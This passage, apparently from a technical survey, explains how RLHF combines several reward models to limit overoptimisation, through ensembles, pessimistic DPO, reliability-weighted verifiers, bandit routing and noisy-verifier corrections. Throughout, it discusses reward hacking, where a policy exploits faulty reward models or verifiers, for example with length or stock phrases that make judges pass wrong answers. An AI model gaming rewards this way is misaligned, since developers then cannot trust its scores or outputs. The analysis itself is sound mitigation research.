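−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) + η × (r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected))²

where η is a small positive number. The extra term pulls the two scores towards opposite sides of zero, which fixes the constant for each prompt. Subtracting one overall average from each reward model, as Gao and colleagues did, removes only the part of the constant that all prompts share. A reward model that learned from absolute ratings, such as labels for toxicity, has no free constant and needs no correction.

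Reward models also disagree for reasons other than these constants. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, attached ten output layers to the same frozen 2-billion-parameter language model and trained them on the same preference data, about 50,000 pairs. The median variance between the ten scores for a response was above 3 on each of four test sets. The ten layers still disagreed on the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, where any constant cancels. Since all ten use the same features, much of that spread probably comes from random starting points and training that stopped early.

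### The 2023 ensemble experiments

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of these rules against overoptimisation in language models. They followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters, a policy with 1.4 billion, and proxy reward models with between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data with the same settings. The members differed only in the random seed, which changed the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

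People who compare responses disagree perhaps a quarter of the time or more, so the researchers also made a version of the data with 25% of the labels wrong. All five reward models learned from the same wrong labels.

The ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model in best-of-n selection, with up to 12,500 responses per prompt and reward models of 44 million parameters. With the wrong labels included, the gain was up to about 75%. The plain mean also produced much of this gain, but it eventually overoptimised when the wrong labels were included. The team saw no overoptimisation under the minimum or the variance penalty.

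Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The team trained the policy for 3,000 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't stop it. Adding a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, stopped it and barely reduced performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a weight of 0.2, which made the policy noticeably worse.

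The variance between the five scores during training helps explain the result. With noisy labels, it grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy trained on the mean, but by only about 20% under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. The policy trained on the mean was producing more outputs on which the reward models disagreed, and the penalty prevented this. Going from three reward models to four helped noticeably, but a fifth added little.

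These results are encouraging, but the setting was favourable because the wrong labels were random, whereas human mistakes tend to follow patterns. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences and found that ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, and that taking the minimum score did worse than the other ways of combining scores they tried.

### Whether scoring too low is the safer mistake

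Both cautious rules make overrating rarer but underrating more common. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, argue that this is a good tradeoff. A prompt usually has many good responses, so a policy that misses one can still find another, but pursuing an overrated response may lead to reward hacking.

In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained against a reward model with five output layers. Training on the lowest of the five scores beat training on the highest on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Over 1,000 steps, training on the highest score improved performance faster at first on some tasks, but performance then declined. Training on the lowest score gave slower, steadier gains. Training on the mean gave results in between, and performance also tended to decline late in training.

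Yan and colleagues don't recommend the pure minimum, which they consider too conservative and too dependent on having the right set of reward models. Their objective is

w × (reward from the most confident output layer) + (1 − w) × (lowest reward)

Each output layer gives a score and a standard deviation, and the most confident layer is the one with the smallest standard deviation. After 800 steps, average accuracy was 2.4 percentage points higher with w = 0.4 than with the most confident layer alone, and 2.0 points higher with w = 0.6.

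How well the argument holds up depends on how many good responses a prompt has. Suppose that each of five reward models gives a good response a wrongly low score 10% of the time, independently. Any one of them can veto a response under the minimum, so it blocks

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

of good responses. A bad response gets through only if all five overrate it, which at the same error rate happens once in 100,000 cases. If a prompt has five quite different good responses, the chance that the minimum blocks all of them is about 1%, and Yan and colleagues are right that the policy will usually find another way. If only one response is acceptable, the chance is 41%.

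Independence between the responses matters here as well. A reward model that gives lower scores to responses with medical warnings will underrate every good answer to a question about a dangerous drug combination, because every good answer contains such a warning, and the policy then has no other good answer to find. The 16 benchmarks mostly measure general knowledge and reasoning, so they would probably not reveal this kind of loss.

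Yan and colleagues also tested what happens when every reward is random. They drew each output layer's score from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and trained for 200 steps. The policy deteriorated most with a single random score, less with the minimum of the random scores, and least with a constant reward. They attribute this to the minimum varying less than a single score, which makes it closer to a constant. That reasoning supports the mean more strongly, because the minimum of five such scores has a standard deviation of 0.67 and their mean has one of 0.45. In GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation, a narrower range of random rewards would give no protection.

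Penalising disagreement can also lower average performance. Banerjee and Gopalan trained 40 small policies with a KL penalty that grew with the disagreement between their ten reward estimates, and 40 with the ordinary KL penalty. They then scored the results with a larger reward model. The starting policy averaged 0.19, the policies trained with the disagreement-based penalty 0.22, and those trained with the ordinary penalty 0.34.

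The cautious policies varied less, with a variance of 0.012 against 0.06 for the ordinary ones. Banerjee and Gopalan present this as a fair exchange for a smaller improvement, and they prove that under their assumptions the cautious method is less likely to end up below the starting policy. Their figures don't clearly support this. If the results follow a normal distribution, about 39% of cautious policies would fall below the starting policy's average, compared with 27% of ordinary ones, because the cautious policies improved so little. The cautious method would do better only in the very worst outcomes.

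### Keeping several reward functions in play

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, propose another response to disagreement besides lowering a score, which is to become less certain about what the right reward is. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. A system that learns from her words will be confident that she prefers toast, and one that learns from her behaviour will be confident that she prefers cake. At least one of them is wrong, but we can't tell which from their conclusions alone.

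Bayes' rule, the standard way to combine two pieces of evidence, works badly here because it can give as much confidence when the sources contradict each other as when they agree. For each candidate reward function, it multiplies the probabilities of the two pieces of evidence. Suppose each source gives the true weights plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. The combined estimate is then the midpoint of the two sources, with variance 1/2, whether they agree exactly or are a hundred units apart.

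Krasheninnikov and colleagues would rather keep a broad set of reward functions that the evidence leaves open. Suppose that an assistant has to book one of four flights for Alice:

| Flight | Price | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | 9 hours |
| 2 | $2 | 5 hours |
| 3 | $6 | 2 hours |
| 4 | $9 | 1 hour |

Alice said she wanted the shortest flight, so the assistant infers that an hour matters nine times as much to her as a dollar. Her past bookings suggest that a dollar matters nine times as much as an hour. The first reward function selects flight 4 and the second selects flight 1. Their average gives a dollar and an hour equal weight and selects flight 2, which neither source favoured. An assistant that considered the whole range of weightings between the two would see that any of the four flights could be the right one, and would ask Alice.

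They want the set to include reward functions that take some weights from each source, in case the sources are wrong about different things, and reward functions whose trade-offs fall between those of the two sources. Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the set should too. Neither source should dominate just because its numbers are larger.

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), works with behaviour instead of weights. It simulates an agent for each of the two reward functions, mixes the agents' behaviour in random proportions, and works out which reward function would explain each mixture. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that following any reward function in the resulting set yields at least as much true reward as following the worse of the two original ones. This guarantees very little if both originals are bad.

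No method can fully satisfy all four properties. In a simulated kitchen, one source strongly favours cake, the other strongly favours toast, and both mildly favour pasta. All three need the same flour. If either source may be wrong about any food, pasta might be the best choice, so the agent should save the flour. If the agent trusts the sources' agreement that pasta is never the first choice, it should make dough, which can be used for both cake and toast. MIRD makes the dough, and a more cautious variant saves the flour. The experiments covered only this small grid world.

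The proposal is hard to apply to ordinary language-model training, which needs a single score for each response. A response's expected reward over a set of reward functions equals its reward under their average, so if an agent can't ask or wait, how widely the functions differ doesn't affect its choices. The differences matter only if the agent can gather more information or the training rule penalises uncertainty directly, as a variance penalty does.

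### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Reward models in an ensemble can share most of their weights. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison of such ensembles in which members with different LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights) resisted reward hacking better than members that differed only in their output layers. Developers can also average the weights of several reward models into a single model, but that leaves no disagreement to measure.

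Other methods estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use the list of numbers e that a reward model computes for a response just before its final score. Their uncertainty is

b × √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

where M summarises the same numbers for all the responses in the preference data and b is a constant. The result is small if the response resembles the training data and large if it doesn't. In tests with a gold reward model, this estimate rose as the proxy score drifted away from the gold score. An ensemble of three smaller reward models, with about the same total size, tracked the drift less well, and on a summarisation task it hardly tracked it at all. Using five small models didn't fix this.

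They also argue that penalising each response separately is too pessimistic. The minimum takes a different worst-case reward model for every response, but only one set of errors can be the real one. Choosing a single worst reward function for the policy as a whole is milder, since

min over r of (average of r(y)) ≥ average of (min over r of r(y))

Their method, AdvPO, does this, and it also measures the policy's reward relative to a set of acceptable reference responses. When GPT-4 and people judged the summarisation task, AdvPO won 67% of comparisons and lost 30% against a policy trained with the same uncertainty estimate but a separate penalty for each response. Much of this advantage comes from the reference responses, since AdvPO also won 74% of comparisons against a version of itself without them.

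Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical responses, then subtracted its prediction error from the reward. The error is larger on unusual responses, so they lose more reward. They trained the network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested the method on best-of-n selection with a 3-billion-parameter policy. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

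| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty clearly limited the decline. But picking the most typical response worked better than relying on the reward model alone on all three benchmarks, and better than combining the two methods on two of them. The reward model's scores must have been very unreliable, especially on BigBench-Hard. With a better reward model, preferring typical responses might exclude more good answers than bad ones.

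*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) scales the reward down where the members of an ensemble disagree and where human annotators disagree. In simple grid worlds, this cut reward hacking by 93.6%. Discounting for annotator disagreement assumes that it is a kind of noise, which is doubtful if the annotators want different things.

### Pessimism without a reward model

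Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It rests on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which can be turned round to give the reward that a policy implies:

r(x, y) = β × log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + a constant for the prompt

Here π is the policy and π₀ is the starting model. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss makes the constant cancel, so training can adjust the policy directly. But the implied reward is estimated from limited data, and DPO treats it as exact.

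*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the minimum to this setting. Its method, PEPO, divides the preference data into L separate parts and trains a policy on each, using LoRA adapters to reduce compute. A response's final probability is proportional to the lowest probability that any of the L policies gives it, after correcting for each policy's free constant on that prompt, which would otherwise distort this minimum too. Because the policies are trained on different data, their errors should be less alike than those in the ensembles of Coste and colleagues, whose members were all trained on the same examples.

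Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee that requires preference data only on the responses a good policy would give, whereas the corresponding guarantee for plain DPO requires data on every response any policy might give. Earlier cautious versions of DPO had similar guarantees, but they required knowing how the responses in the data were generated, which developers often don't know when the responses come from other companies' models. The proof assumes finite lists of prompts and responses, and its error bound grows with the length of both, so it supports the principle more than it predicts results for a real language model.

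In experiments, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. PEPO's win rate peaked at 76% for a Llama model and 87% for a Mistral model, compared with 71% and 83% for the better of two earlier cautious methods. Two or three ensemble members were enough, and for two of the models adding more worsened the results because each member then had less data.

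A practical drawback of PEPO is that all its members have to run whenever it generates a response. The exact version draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability that depends on the others, so it slows down on prompts where the members disagree. A faster version combines the members token by token. Neither version produces a single set of weights that a developer could train further.

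*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that, for reasoning models, more conservative early training on fixed data can worsen reward hacking when the policy later trains on its own responses. The paper tests the common assumption that early caution makes this later training safer.

### When the minority is right

The variance of a set of scores can be the same whether the outlier is high or low. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a variance of 0.14, and so do scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. A high variance shows that at least one reward model is wrong, but not which one, so the penalty is the same whether the outlier is mistaken or is the only model to have judged the response correctly.

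The penalty at least moves the combined score in the right direction when a lone low score is right, because only one reward model has detected a dangerous error, but it moves the score in the wrong direction when a lone high score is right. Suppose a policy solves a mathematics problem by an unusual route that only the third reward model scores correctly, so the solution gets 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0. A routine, incomplete answer gets 0.44 from all three. The correct solution wins on the mean, by 0.47 to 0.44. With λ = 0.5 it drops to 0.40 and loses, because the routine answer stays at 0.44. It also loses under the minimum, where it gets 0.2.

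Reducing λ to below 0.19 would save the correct solution, but offsetting the faulty score of 3.0 for response C requires a λ of at least 0.22, so no single λ handles both cases. To treat them differently, a developer would need to know more about the third reward model than that it disagrees, such as how often it has been right about similar responses.

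## Weighting reward models by estimated reliability

The mean, the median, the minimum and the variance penalty do not depend on which reward model gave which score. On one view, this is the central weakness of training on several rewards, and cautious rules only limit the damage. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* that a plain average assumes every verifier is equally good, so poor ones can dominate it.

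A weighted sum with fixed weights can favour the better reward models, but it assumes that each model is as reliable on one input as on another. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) gives a counterexample from RewardBench 2, a benchmark of reward models. The top-ranked model overall beats the runner-up on mathematics and safety but loses to it on factual accuracy.

### What good weights are worth

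Suppose that several judges each pass or fail a response, half of all responses are good, and the judges' errors are independent. If a judge is right with probability p about good and bad responses alike, Bayes' rule gives its verdict a weight of

log(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds that the response is good equal the total weight of the judges that pass it minus the total weight of those that fail it. A judge with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.20, one with 60% gets 0.41, and one that guesses at random gets zero. A judge that is right only 30% of the time gets −0.85, because the opposite of its verdict is right 70% of the time.

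If the 90% judge passes a response and two 60% judges fail it, the majority verdict is a fail. But the log-odds that the response is good are 2.20 − 0.41 − 0.41 = 1.39, a probability of 80%. Six 60% judges would have to disagree with the 90% judge to outweigh it. Over many responses, a majority vote of these three judges is right 79% of the time, which is worse than using the 90% judge alone.

Equal weights work just as well when the judges are closer in accuracy. With accuracies of 90%, 80% and 80%, the two weaker judges together outweigh the strongest, so the weighted verdict always matches the majority verdict, and both are right 93% of the time.

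Many verifiers give more reliable passes than fails, or the reverse. If a program passes 70% of correct answers and only 1% of wrong ones, a pass raises the log-odds that an answer is correct by log(0.70/0.01) = 4.25, which is nearly conclusive. A fail changes them by log(0.30/0.99) = −1.19, about as much as a fail from a judge that is 77% accurate on both correct and wrong answers.

For numerical scores with independent errors that average zero, the best weights are proportional to 1/variance. This weighting handles both of the cases that no single disagreement penalty could. The unusual but correct proof had scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0. If the third reward model's errors on mathematics have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the others' have 0.5, the proof's combined score is 0.94, far above the routine answer's 0.44. The bad response C had scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0. If the third model's errors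 on that kind of response have a standard deviation of 2 and the others' have 0.2, C's combined score is 0.16, below the best response's 0.75.

The third model gets nearly all the weight in one case and almost none in the other, so the weights have to depend on the input. This can improve accuracy substantially. Suppose one judge is right on 95% of mathematical questions and 55% of factual ones, and a second judge is the reverse. On an equal mix of the two kinds of question, any fixed weighting of the judges is right 75% of the time, whereas following the specialist on each question is right 95% of the time.

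A drawback of reliability weights is that they concentrate trust in the models judged most reliable. Under the exponential formula for the best policy with β = 0.1, an error of 1 in a reward model with weight 1/3 multiplies a response's odds by 28. In the example above, the third model has a weight of 0.93 on mathematics, so the same error multiplies the odds by about 10,000. A policy trained with such weights gets a more accurate reward on most responses but is much more exposed to the trusted model's rare large mistakes.

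### Estimating accuracy without labels

Developers can measure a judge's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with trusted labels, but those are often scarce. With three or more judges, developers can sometimes estimate accuracy from how often the judges agree, because accurate judges agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do.

Write each verdict, and the truth, as +1 or −1. A judge with accuracy p then has a correlation of 2p − 1 with the truth. If two judges' errors are independent, the correlation between their verdicts is the product

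(2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1)

Judges with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 60% would produce this pattern:

| Pair of judges | How often they agree | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 66% | 0.32 |
| 90% and 60% | 58% | 0.16 |
| 70% and 60% | 54% | 0.08 |

A developer who saw only the correlations could work backwards. Multiplying the two that involve the first judge and dividing by the third leaves (2p₁ − 1)², so

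2p₁ − 1 = √(0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08) = 0.8

and p₁ is 90%. The same calculation recovers the other two accuracies.

With only two judges, the developer has one correlation from which to estimate two accuracies. A correlation of 0.32 fits accuracies of 90% and 70%, 70% and 90%, or 78% for both. No amount of data on the judges' disagreements can show which one is wrong more often.

The general version of this idea dates to 1979, when the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to combine clinicians' conflicting assessments of the same patients. Their model gives each clinician a separate error rate for each true answer. A common way to fit the model is to start from the majority verdicts, estimate each clinician's error rates as if those verdicts were true, use the error rates to re-estimate the true answers, and repeat until the estimates stop changing.

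The three-judge formula depends on several assumptions:

- Once the truth is fixed, the judges' errors are independent. Judges that share mistakes agree more often and so look more accurate than they are.
- Half the responses are good. If nearly all of them were, two judges that passed everything would agree constantly without any ability to tell good from bad. The Dawid–Skene model can handle other proportions.
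- Each judge is equally accurate on good and bad responses. The Dawid–Skene model drops this assumption too.
- Each judge's accuracy is the same on every response, including those that the policy writes later in training.
- Most of the judges do better than chance. Accuracies of 10%, 30% and 40% would produce exactly the same correlations as 90%, 70% and 60%.

Separating weak judges from useless ones also takes a lot of data. A correlation estimated from 1,000 responses has a standard error of about 0.03. If the 0.08 in the table came out as 0.11, the best judge's estimated accuracy would drop to 84%, and at 0.05 it would exceed 100%.

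### Weaver: weighting 33 verifiers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried these ideas on a large pool of real verifiers in a 2025 system called Weaver. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct wrote 100 responses to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. The 33 verifiers, a mix of reward models and prompted language models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, then scored every response to try to choose a correct one.

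The verifiers' success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points on the same task. With weights learned from correct labels, the verifiers selected a correct response up to 11.2 points more often than with equal weights. That figure is an upper limit, because the researchers fitted the weights on labels for the same questions they used for testing. When they fitted the weights on 1% of the labels, accuracy fell by about 20 points on average.

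Weaver also uses labels for about 1% of the data, typically 5 to 10 questions, but relies on them much less. It first puts all scores on a scale from 0 to 1. It then uses the labels to set the cut-off that turns scores into pass-or-fail votes, and to estimate how many responses are correct. Next, it drops verifiers that vote the same way almost every time. It estimates the error rates of the rest from how often each pair agrees, much as in the three-judge example but with separate rates for correct and incorrect responses. Finally, it uses Bayes' rule to turn the votes into a probability that each response is correct, and selects the response with the highest probability.

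The table gives the percentage of questions for which each method chose a correct response.

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 78.0 | 42.9 | 69.9 |
| Most common answer | 83.0 | 47.4 | 74.4 |
| Equal average of ten leading reward models | 75.4 | 41.3 | 71.4 |
| Logistic regression on 1% of the labels | 70.5 | 55.9 | 72.1 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 90.2 |
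| Perfect choice | 98.6 | 81.0 | 92.0 |

Badly estimated weights can be worse than none. On MATH500, verifier weights fitted to a handful of labelled questions did worse than ignoring the verifiers and taking the first response.

The gap between Weaver and the equal average overstates the value of weighting because the two methods used different pools of verifiers. When both used the same pool, Weaver's advantage was 2.4 to 10.1 points. Much of that may come from identifying useless verifiers rather than from distinguishing finely between good ones. In a separate comparison, dropping the verifiers with lopsided votes raised Weaver's average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2% and its accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 52.0% to 72.7%.

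These results are good evidence that reliability weights help to select among finished answers, but they don't show that the weights would help to train a policy. Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy on the same responses it chooses between, and the model that generates them never changes. A policy in training would move towards whatever the weighted combination overrates. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list training as future work.

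A small model with about 400 million parameters, trained to imitate Weaver's combined verdicts, kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy while using 0.03% of the computing. But the small model is a single learned judge with its own errors, which a policy could exploit.

### LASeR: choosing a reward model during training

*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) trains policies using one reward model at a time instead of combining scores. It treats the choice of reward model as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which someone must choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. For example, a gambler facing a row of slot machines has to divide time between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better.

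The main experiments used four reward models with 7 billion parameters each and a Llama 3 policy with 8 billion. Each training step goes as follows.

1. The policy turns each of 16 prompts into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists, c, represents the batch.
2. For each reward model k, the bandit computes cᵀθ_k + α × √(cᵀ A_k⁻¹ c) and picks the model with the highest total. The first term is the payoff that past batches predict. The second is a bonus, which is larger if the bandit has rarely used that model on similar prompts.
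3. The policy writes 30 responses to each prompt, the chosen reward model scores them, and the scores yield pairs of better and worse responses.
4. The policy trains on the pairs with DPO. For reasoning tasks, the loss also includes a term that makes the better response more likely.
5. The bandit takes the negative of the training loss, rescaled to between 0 and 1, as the payoff, and updates θ_k and A_k for the model it used.

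The bonus has the same form as the uncertainty estimate in AdvPO, but AdvPO penalizes responses with high uncertainty, whereas the bonus encourages trying reward models with high uncertainty.

The table shows average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks.

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 71.8 |
| Average of the four scores | 73.7 |
| Random reward model for each batch | 74.7 |
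| Reward model with the best benchmark rank | 74.9 |
| Pairs on which the reward models agree most | 75.4 |
| LASeR | 76.3 |

LASeR took about half as long to train as averaging. On open-ended instructions, its responses beat those from training with averaging in 73% of comparisons and those from training with the top-ranked single reward model in 56%.

Choosing a reward model at random also beat averaging, so averaging was a weak baseline here. The scores were log-likelihoods from four different models and were not put on a common scale. The method that used only agreement between rankings avoids that problem, and LASeR beat that method by 0.9 points. The lead is small but probably real, since it recurred when the researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

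### Whether LASeR measures reliability

A serious objection to LASeR is that its payoff measures how easily the policy learns a reward model's rankings, not whether those rankings are right. The loss is low when the policy has learned to favour the responses that the reward model ranked higher. Suppose one reward model always prefers the longer response. The policy learns this quickly, and its preference margin on those pairs reaches 2, for a DPO loss of 0.13. If another reward model makes accurate but subtle judgements and the margin reaches only 0.2, the loss is 0.60, so the bandit would favour the model that rewards length.

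Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge a related risk that the bandit might favour a reward model just because it is built on the same language model as the policy.

The experiments also provide evidence that the loss tracked reliability. On mathematical prompts, the bandit used the Qwen reward model about half the time, and Qwen outscores two of the other reward models by 15 to 20 points on RewardBench's reasoning questions. On creative writing, the bandit used those two more, and they outscore Qwen by nearly 40 points on RewardBench's chat questions. The bandit had no access to these RewardBench scores. In a further test, the reward models it picked agreed with RewardBench's labels more often than any single reward model did.

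Surprisingly, a version of LASeR whose payoff used the correct answers averaged 73.9%, worse than the version that used the loss. Its payoff was the accuracy of the preferred response minus the accuracy of the other one. This is zero whenever both are right or both are wrong, so it may have carried too little information. The result therefore doesn't show that the loss is a better guide to reliability than correctness.

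The robustness tests don't settle the matter either. Adding random noise to the reward scores lowered LASeR's performance by 0.55 points at one noise level, against 1.6 for a method that used the reward models in a fixed order. But random noise makes rankings hard to learn, which is what the loss detects. A second test, closer to the objection, added automatic measures of reasoning that correlate poorly with human judgement. LASeR lost 0.13 points and the fixed-order method lost 2.15. Neither test was designed to include a reward model that is consistently wrong in an easily learned way, which is the case that matters most.

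### Choosing a reward model for each comparison

LASeR picks one reward model for a whole batch, and Wu and Lu object that the prompts in a batch may suit different ones. They add that LASeR can settle on a poor model too early, and that it starts without an estimate of which models are good. Their alternative, BayesianRouter, chooses a reward model for each pair of responses and starts learning how reliable each model is before training begins.

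It first runs every reward model on preference pairs with known answers and records which ones were right. A small network, the router, reads the prompt and both responses and gives each reward model an ability score. Where reward model n was right and reward model m was wrong, training minimises

−log σ(s_n − s_m)

The loss has the Bradley–Terry form but compares reward models instead of responses. A second output predicts whether each reward model is right, so response pairs on which all the reward models agree still contribute to training.

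During policy training, a bandit takes over from these estimates. It keeps a normal distribution for each reward model's expected payoff, draws one value from each, and uses the model with the highest draw. A model with an uncertain payoff sometimes gets a high draw, so it still gets tried. Wu and Lu report that this method outperforms single reward models, ensembles and LASeR on tests of instruction-following and reasoning. They tested it only with DPO, so the results may not carry over to PPO or GRPO. The bandit's later updates also rely on feedback from the policy, so the labels anchor the reliability estimates only at the start.

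Labelled examples don't guarantee a good router. Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on RewardBench to choose between their four reward models, and the resulting policy averaged 74.6%, no better than with random choices. More specific weights can also reduce accuracy. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues sorted questions into five groups by difficulty and fitted separate Weaver weights to each, average accuracy with the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 85.8% to 79.3%. A likely reason is that each set of weights was estimated from less data.

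Routing needs only one reward model call per comparison, but it makes no use of the other models. If three reward models are each 80% accurate and their errors are independent, routing to any one of them gives 80% accuracy, while a majority vote gives about 90%. Routing therefore makes most sense when the reward models have different specialities, or when running all of them would take too much compute.

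Some recent methods also change the weights during training, but for reasons unrelated to reliability. GDPO, a variant of GRPO, standardises each reward separately before combining them with fixed weights. *JudgePanel* (2026) instead adjusts the weights according to how training is progressing on each reward, and *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shifts weight away from rewards the policy can barely improve on. Both aim to focus training where it is still useful. Neither criterion would detect a faulty reward, and a policy that had only begun to exploit one would still have plenty to gain from it.

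### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a verifier is wrong, another option is to adjust its verdicts. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, consider a verifier that wrongly passes a fraction a of bad responses and wrongly fails a fraction b of good ones. Their "backward" correction replaces each verdict r, which is 1 or 0, with

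(r − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 10% and b = 20%, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.14. Good responses then average 1 and bad ones average 0, as they would under a perfect verifier.

The "forward" correction requires only b. It multiplies the update for a passed response by b and the update for a failed one by b − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. The multiplier then averages zero for good responses and −0.7 for bad ones, so the average update points in the same direction as with a perfect verifier but is 30% smaller.

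Both corrections only rescale the verdicts and add a constant, so GRPO's standardisation within each group cancels them. If one of four responses passes, the corrected rewards of 1.29, −0.14, −0.14 and −0.14 give the same advantages as the raw rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 (+1.73 for the pass and −0.58 for each failure). Cai and colleagues therefore omit the division by each group's standard deviation, and the forward version also omits the subtraction of the mean.

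Their main experiments trained four small models on mathematics, with a program as the verifier. The program sometimes rejected correct answers because of their format, so a small language model called TinyV rechecked a random sample of the rejections to estimate b. Suppose the program passes 400 answers and fails 600, and TinyV rechecks 60 of the failures and overturns 12. Then about 120 of the 600 failures were correct, so b is 120/(400 + 120), or 23%. The estimate assumes that the program never passes a wrong answer and that TinyV is right whenever it overturns a verdict.

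The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on six benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Program | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Language-model judge | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
| Program, with TinyV overturning rejections | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
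| Program, with forward correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

Letting TinyV overturn the program's verdicts made three of the four models worse than using the program alone. Using TinyV's rechecks to estimate an error rate gave the best result for all four. This fits the view that information about a verifier's reliability can be more useful than a second verifier's verdicts.

The gain may have another source, though. Errors at a constant rate only weaken the training signal, so there may be little to correct. The corrected runs also compute advantages differently from ordinary GRPO, and that change alone might account for some of the improvement. The exact rate can't have mattered much in a test with artificial errors and a true b of 20%, because the forward correction worked about equally well with b set anywhere from 10% to 30%.

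Real error rates vary between responses. Cai and colleagues tested a case where the verifier rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of incorrect ones. Training on the raw verdicts left the smaller Qwen model at 17.6%, below where it started, while the corrected versions reached 31.2% and 31.9%.

If a verifier accepts only certain answer formats, a policy can adapt harmlessly by using those formats. Phrases that cause the verifier to pass wrong answers are more dangerous. Cai and colleagues cite work in which language-model judges passed between 35% and 67% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. If such a phrase accounts for all of a verifier's false passes, the backward correction still gives every response that contains it a reward of 1.29, whether the response is right or wrong, because the formula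 uses only the average error rate.

Developers can also discard doubtful training signals instead of correcting them. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) brings together several such methods for training with few trusted labels. One method decides which new responses to train on by comparing the policy's internal representations of them with those of verified examples. In some set-ups, training with 10% of the labels did better than training with all of them. These methods estimate the reliability of individual training signals but don't compare reward models with one another.

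Verdicts from several verifiers still need weighting after they are corrected for error rates. Suppose a weak verifier is wrong 40% of the time and a strong one 5% of the time, on good and bad responses alike. Backward correction turns verdicts of 1 and 0 into 3 and −2 for the weak verifier, and into 1.06 and −0.06 for the strong one. Both are then right on average, but in a plain sum, a wrong verdict from the weak verifier shifts the total by 5, compared with 1.1 for the strong one. Weighting each verifier by 1/variance reverses this, so that the strong verifier's verdict counts about 23 times as much as the weak one's.

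## Treating disagreement as a conflict between aims

Reliability weights help a developer decide which reward model to trust, but they can't resolve a conflict between aims such as helpfulness and safety. On one view, most disagreement in real training runs comes from such conflicts, so the developer has to manage a trade-off rather than find a faulty reward model.

Agreement rates among the people who label responses give some evidence for this. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The workers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on harmlessness, but only 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. So some of the disagreement in overall preferences comes from people balancing the two aims differently. Separating the aims removed only a small part of the disagreement,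 though, and the rest must have other causes.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum sets an exchange rate between aims. With a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on safety, one point of safety is worth two-thirds of a point of helpfulness on every prompt. The rate is at least explicit, but some sensible compromises can't win at any rate. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses:

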